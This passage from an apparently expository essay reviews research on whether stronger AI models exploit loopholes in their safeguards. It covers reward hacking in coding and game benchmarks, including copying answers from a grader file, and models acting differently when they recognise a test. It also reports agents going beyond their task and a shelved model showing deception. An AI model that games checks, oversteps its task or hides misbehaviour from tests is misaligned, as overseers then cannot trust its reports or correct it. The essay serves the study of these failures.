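If the load outgrows the margin, more capable models should exploit flaws more when the safeguards stay the same. Defenders of the conditional reply would instead expect exploitation to depend on training, so that at every level of capability badly trained models exploit flaws and well-trained ones do not.

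Counting exploits separates these predictions less well than it seems to, because a model has to find a loophole before it can use it:

exploitation rate = share of loopholes found × share of those used.

Suppose an older model and a newer one work on the same tasks.

| Model | Loopholes found | Used, of those found | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer | 80% | 10% | 8% |
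| Newer, if its restraint fails | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The newer model exploits flaws less often because its values have improved faster than its search has widened. But if those values failed in an unfamiliar situation, it would exploit flaws four times as often as the older model did. Most studies report only how often a model exploits flaws, which is the last column. A falling rate shows that the margin has kept up so far, but the load may still have grown.

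### Stronger models on the same tasks

Zhao and colleagues, whose SpecBench tasks produced the fake compiler, compared OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several Chinese models. They used each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a rough measure of capability. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, but even the strongest had a gap.

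This counts against the simplest version of the growing-load argument, since every model faced the same visible tests. It is unclear how strongly, because the gap between visible and hidden test results reflects both gaming and poor programming. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was little more than the share of hidden tests a program failed. Stronger models could therefore have smaller gaps because they write better programs.

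They also tried strengthening the safeguard by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. They think richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that handle more than text. Larger models hacked less and gained more from a better reward, but no combination of size, reward and data eliminated the hacking. The lowest rate, 11.9%, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better reward and clean data.

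Another experiment points the other way. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models hacked visibly only above a certain size. When asked directly, the same models could also predict what the automated checker would accept. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it. This roughly matches the table above, where capability raises the share of loopholes found and training lowers the share used. The researchers found the effect in more than one family of models, but only in this environment.

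*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) came closer to changing size alone. It used AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, each with an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should go round a track and earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn reward by stepping on and off one arrow forever. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalised for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want it to take the long way whether or not the supervisor is there.

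Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, received the same reinforcement learning. Before training, all four did so badly that no gap between the two rewards appeared. Training produced a gap at every size.

| Puzzle | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
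| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

The best possible hidden reward in Boat Race is about 50, so both models learned only the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap in Absent Supervisor as narrower at 14 billion parameters, though by these rounded figures it is 15 points at both sizes. The figures for 7 billion parameters leave out one of three training runs, which stalled, and the runs at 14 billion had not fully converged.

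A tenfold increase in size did not fix the problem. The experiment can't show whether size makes it worse, because both exploits are so simple that even the smallest models found them early. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid goes straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries the safer route and training cannot reinforce it. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it.

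### The same model with more search

Different models differ in their training and aims as well as their capability, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Developers can avoid this problem by testing one model and letting it reason for longer, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did in eight settings. Besides the missing article and the sales quota, these included a customer-service job in which the model could withhold a rating link from angry customers, and an email job in which it could hide a message recommending a rival assistant.

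One study compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, and all six exploited their instructions more often at high effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low and high effort meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. The error bars overlapped for three models, but if effort made no difference, the chance of all six rising would be about 1 in 64. The effect was small and uneven, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. With no reasoning, the two Claude models had their highest exploitation rate or tied for it.

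A wider search raised exploitation a little, as the growing-load argument predicts. But the researchers deliberately made most of the exploits easy enough for weak models to carry out, so the extra search may have had little left to find. Using easy exploits lets them compare tendencies across many models, though they acknowledge that it may miss more complicated exploits.

SpecBench tests extra search more harshly by letting agents revise a program many times. More revision didn't close the gap between visible and hidden scores. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap often widened as the search continued. Claude Code ended with gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three procedures for choosing which version to revise.

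Training made a larger difference than reasoning effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Exploitation rose fourfold on average in the coding settings and by 43% in the other settings. Some of the first models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

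*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an even larger difference between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek post-trained V3 mostly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero in 13.9%. If each task in a chain counts separately, each model did 180 tasks, so these rates match 1 exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. The difference is far too large to be luck, but the models' post-training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

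These results fit the conditional reply fairly well, since exploitation varied with training. One of the 13 models that Thaman tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never exploited a flaw in the standard tasks. But developers use reinforcement learning because it makes models more capable, so in practice capability and exploitation tend to rise together unless a developer acts to separate them.

Thaman also found that simple repairs cut exploitation by 88% overall without reducing success. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain entries, but instead copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. The repair was to remove access to that file. Developers can therefore use simple repairs to restore a margin against loopholes they know about.

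### Harder tasks

The clearest pattern in these studies concerns task difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave models text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, along with a mock file system containing loopholes, including a file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. Because the researchers had planted the loopholes, they could detect every use automatically, without judging the model's intentions.

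The researchers made three of the games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Five models played each version ten times. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Forbidding hacks reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Threatening a model with replacement made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when threatened. Once a model had hacked in a series of Wordle games, it almost always did so again.

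Roth and colleagues then ran 12 models on 21 games. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They also roughly measured each model's skill by how often it won without hacking. The correlation between skill and hacking was about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest player, Gemma 4. A game's difficulty therefore predicted hacking better than the model's skill did. Some of these hacks may not have been attempts to cheat, since the standard instructions didn't forbid reading other files and a model might open one while exploring.

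The other studies also found that exploitation increases with difficulty. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had more on harder versions, and suggests that their training suppresses exploitation only when they can find an honest solution. In SpecBench, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. The worst gap was 21 points below 10,000 lines of code and reached 100 above 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs were also troublesome.

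People give stronger models harder work, so exploitation may stay at about the same level even as models improve. The SpecBench results are consistent with this, since gaps were smaller for stronger models but larger for longer programs.

### Scattered errors and directed ones

These studies all count failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what failures have in common. If a system's own search works against a safeguard, its errors should tend in one direction. Scattered errors would look more like random accidents.

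The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and compared the answers. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely single answers scatter around that average. The total splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its errors are all scatter. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A. If each answer is written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and error is measured as squared distance from the right answer, the results are as follows.

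| Answers over many tries | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The main results use a related measure based on KL divergence, but the researchers report similar patterns with a squared measure like this one. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on hard science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently nearly every time.

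Their firmest finding is that scatter made up a larger share of a model's errors the longer the model reasoned or acted. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more scattered but about as accurate.

In the Qwen3 models, which went up to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

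Hägele and colleagues explain this by saying that a language model steers towards a goal only if its training makes it do so, and that small deviations add up over a long task when nothing corrects them. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unwanted goal. Averaging several attempts reduces scatter in proportion to their number but does not reduce bias, and a developer can't average actions that have already taken effect.

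If the researchers are right, this weakens the hostile reading, in which an AI keeps working towards an aim that its designers did not intend. It weakens the selective reading much less, because the tasks in these experiments had well-defined right answers. The researchers worry that where developers specify the training goal badly, as with the fake compiler, the resulting bias will come to dominate as other errors shrink, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. The stakes reading is unaffected, since a scattered error can also cause a reactor meltdown.

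*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), by RobertM, argues that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. He also objects that the paper's measure of incoherence would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent, and he questions why that should reassure anyone.

The last row of the table shows what he means. That model makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong, yet its incoherence is 90% because it is usually right. If B were a particular harmful act, a model that committed it in one run out of ten would score as mostly incoherent. This can't fully explain the results, since incoherence fell with model size on easy questions, but it makes a high figure hard to interpret when errors are rare.

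In the comments under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded that some of their wording overstated what the results meant for alignment. They revised their blog post, which now calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent. One of them defended the paper itself. He thought a model with tiny bias would be much safer, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ from run to run. When RobertM complained that the paper assumes deceptive AI away, he replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias. That is true only if a test catches it acting, and the hospital's third AI in the earlier example would have made no errors until it took the money.

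*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers. A long chain of reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than software repairs, where longer runs were also more scattered. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that scatter has at least three causes, which need different remedies.

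RobertM also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. The researcher who defended the paper replied that companies work to reduce total error, not to change its mix of bias and variance. Both may be right, in which case long tasks will fail less often, but the remaining failures may still be scattered.

### An attacker from outside

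*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) also measured what happens when attack and defence grow together, but the attacker was a person with a search program, not the model. The researchers trained models to classify text, for instance to recognize spam. The attacker tried to make the model misclassify a message by adding a short string to the end. In the strongest attack, the program started with ten tokens and repeatedly replaced one at a time with a token that confused the model more.

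Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Using more computing power for the attack, however, raised its success rate smoothly at every model size.

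The defenders then trained the models on successful attacks, which made them harder to attack. Howe and colleagues measured how much more compute an attacker needed to keep a fixed success rate as the defender used more compute for this training. If the attacker's compute rose with the square root of the defender's (an exponent of 0.5), quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute needed for an attack. The measured exponents varied but were below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute.

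The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more resources than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the work, Gleave (2024) noted that defenders were still using orders of magnitude more resources than attackers. He thought the balance stayed about the same as models grew, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

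These results support one part of the growing-load argument, the claim that more search reliably finds more failures, even in a model that developers have hardened. They can't show whether an AI would search for failures in its own safeguards, since the experimenters supplied the attacker's skill and motive.

### Two cases from 2026

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had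 gone far beyond their task, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Both cases fit the view that the load grows with capability. But nobody has published a comparison with a weaker model under the same conditions, so neither case shows that capability was the cause. The developer of the shelved model also rechecked its margin before any release, as critics of the fifth premise said developers would.

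### Weaknesses in the evidence

These comparisons rarely hold safeguards fixed, because each new model usually comes with new safety training and companies train their models differently. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not infer a general effect of size from hacking rates across models. Such rates do not separate size from training, prompting, architecture or the choice of tasks. If a developer's safety training improves quickly, its models' hacking rate could fall even as the load on alignment grows. Alignment training that works in the tests may also not carry over to other situations.

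The measures of capability are also coarse. MMLU tests general knowledge, which is only loosely related to skill at finding holes in a test suite. Parameter count is a poor way to compare models from different companies, because a small model trained with newer methods can outperform a larger, older one. Raising reasoning effort gives a model longer to work on a problem but doesn't add to its knowledge. A model can rank higher on one measure without ranking higher on another, which may be one reason the studies disagree.

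Models may also behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw models remark on being tested, but very rarely. They consider this rate a lower bound, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it and companies hide much of their models' reasoning. If stronger models recognize tests more often, tests will understate misbehavior most in the most capable models. Training can add to the problem, as when Google's accidental penalty led models to leave more short cuts unmentioned.

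In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies such as deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole tendency, and whether its results would hold in real use. No study rated high on the last of these. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for reward hacking, which came from two studies, to be "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limits, not that the risk is small.

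The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't assess the newer agents in SpecBench. The weakness it identifies still applies to most of the studies above. For example, people seldom ask an AI to play Wordle with access to a file containing the answer. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous tendencies responsibly, so weak evidence may reflect a limit on what they can safely do.

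### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would vary only capability. Every model would have the same training recipe, training data, instructions, tools, time, visible tests and access to the scoring code. Çağatan and Zhao came close to this, but they used exploits that every model could find.

The loopholes would therefore have to range from obvious to obscure. Roth and colleagues built part of what is needed, with six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions tell the model where the solution file is. At the hardest, the file is encrypted and buried among many others, with the key in another folder. A stronger model should find loopholes at harder levels, which would give a rough measure of how much margin remains.

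Researchers would then measure the two shares separately. In separate sets of runs, they would count how many loopholes the model found when told to look for them, and how many it used when given the task without that hint. Thaman draws a similar distinction between the ability to cheat and the tendency to cheat when an honest solution exists. If the first share rose with capability and the second stayed level, exploitation would rise as the growing-load argument predicts. If the second fell fast enough to offset the rise in the first, the results would support the conditional reply, at least within the range of the tests.

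Researchers should give every model the same tasks, and also give each model tasks that it can complete honestly about half the time. A stronger model has less need to cheat when the tasks are the same, so the second set would show what happens when people give more capable models harder tasks.

*EvalSafetyGap* lists what such a report should state, including what counts as one trial, how many independent runs there were, who decides what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Most of these studies give too little weight to the number of runs. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in exploitation from 2% to 4%. Thaman used about 180 tasks per model, and Roth and colleagues did ten runs at each level of difficulty.

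Identical training is the hardest condition to meet. Academic researchers can afford it only for small models, such as the ones in the gridworlds. The companies that could do it with large models change their training methods with each new model, because they want it to be better aligned than the last.
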